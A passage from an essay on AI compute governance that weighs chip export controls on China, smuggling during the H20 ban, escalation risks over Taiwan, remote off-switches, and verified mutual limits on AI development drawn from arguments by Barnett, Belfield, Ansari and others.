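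Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, and classes the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, he argues that governments should act now to find existing stocks of chips and keep chipmaking concentrated. He expects this to cost fairly little but does not estimate how much.

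Barnett also wants companies to rent out compute from a few large data centres instead of selling chips to many small buyers. This could conflict with keeping a lead over China. A Chinese company gets much the same compute from a rented chip as from a smuggled one, but the rented chip stays in a known building where its owner can switch it off. The American rule against renting may help preserve the lead, but if it drives more buyers to smugglers, it could also make a future pause harder to enforce.

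### Objections to the controls

Controls raise the incentive to evade them, as restricting the H20 seems to have done. Belfield replies that the incentive already exists under the present export controls, which is true but doesn't show that stricter ones would work. A better reply is that more smuggling undermines a control only to the extent that smuggled chips replace the ones the control kept out.

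The 2025 ban on the H20 may have come close to failing this test. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold $1 billion of chips during the ban, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's conversion. If China had imported its 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s at a steady rate over about 15 months, it would have received the same amount in three months of legal imports. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban, so those sales did not replace all of the lost H20s, but undetected smuggling may have made up much of the rest.

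Controls may also speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls accelerate the rival's innovation, while very loose ones allow constant evasion. Belfield replies that China remains years, if not decades, from independence. That helps a government that wants a lead for the next few years, but it is less reassuring for one that wants a treaty, because American companies cannot put location checks into Chinese chips. Ansari fears that chipmaking will spread to more countries in about the time it takes to develop the hardware a treaty would need, in which case the controls would have gained time for a treaty without leading to one.

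The third danger is escalation, as in Japan's response to the 1941 oil embargo. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island, so a Chinese government that could neither buy nor make enough chips might have one more reason to use force. The comparison is loose, because Japan's navy was using up its oil, whereas the chips China already has keep working, and China turned away many of the chips the United States offered it in 2026. An invader could make little use of Taiwan's factories without foreign machines and materials. But China could reduce the American lead just by stopping production there, because American companies depend on those factories far more than Chinese companies do.

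Enforcement has its own risks. Barnett accepts that governments might in extreme cases have to use military force to stop forbidden AI development, but he also warns that a war between the United States and China would prevent any agreement between them. Remote off-switches could enforce a limit without military force, but they would give the states that make chips power over every state that imports them, and Ansari expects importing states to resist this. Engineers could design the switches so that several governments must approve a shutdown, though nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

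Belfield argues that a Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile to China than the present controls, because China could regain access by accepting inspections. This is a fair point if Washington would honour the offer, but China has reason to doubt that after Washington's reversals over the H20.

### Reducing the incentive itself

A government may want more compute mainly because it fears what its rival will do with more. A verified mutual limit would reduce that fear. In Gan's example, each government values mutual restraint at 2.5, a race at 1.0, advancing alone at 3.2, and holding back alone at 0.6. Without inspection, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0. Enough inspection makes secret cheating unattractive and allows both to get 2.5, minus the burden of inspection. But if either government expects the other to race anyway, it will race too.

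The limit lasts longer if the two sides also gain something from it. In the example, it lasts about 25 months instead of 19 if both governments verifiably carry out the same safety research during the pause. Barnett suggests the governments start by telling each other where their largest data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

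Hardware might also help governments trust each other. Aarne and Petrie suggest using guarantees built into chips to protect the balance of power between states and each state's sovereignty. If two rival blocs distrust each other's engineering, each could build one of two security processors for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed.

Shared access could give a government many of the benefits of AI without its own stock of chips. Belfield's agreement would reward members with chip imports, much as cheap American fuel drew Sweden towards reactors less useful for making weapons. That offer might appeal to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, but probably less to China, which seems to want to avoid depending on American chips. A shared data centre that no single government could shut down would address that concern better than imports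 that the United States can stop.

A threat to withdraw access works only on a state that already has access. Taiwan and South Korea depended on American reactor fuel. China has little legal access to the best American chips, so the United States has little left to withhold. Selling China more chips would give the United States something to withdraw, but would also narrow the American lead.

Even a successful agreement between governments would leave companies with an economic incentive to smuggle. They want chips to serve customers as well as to train new models, and Barnett's proposed agreement would let them go on doing so. That makes a limit easier for both countries to accept, but it also means inspectors would have to find the forbidden chips within a very large legal trade.
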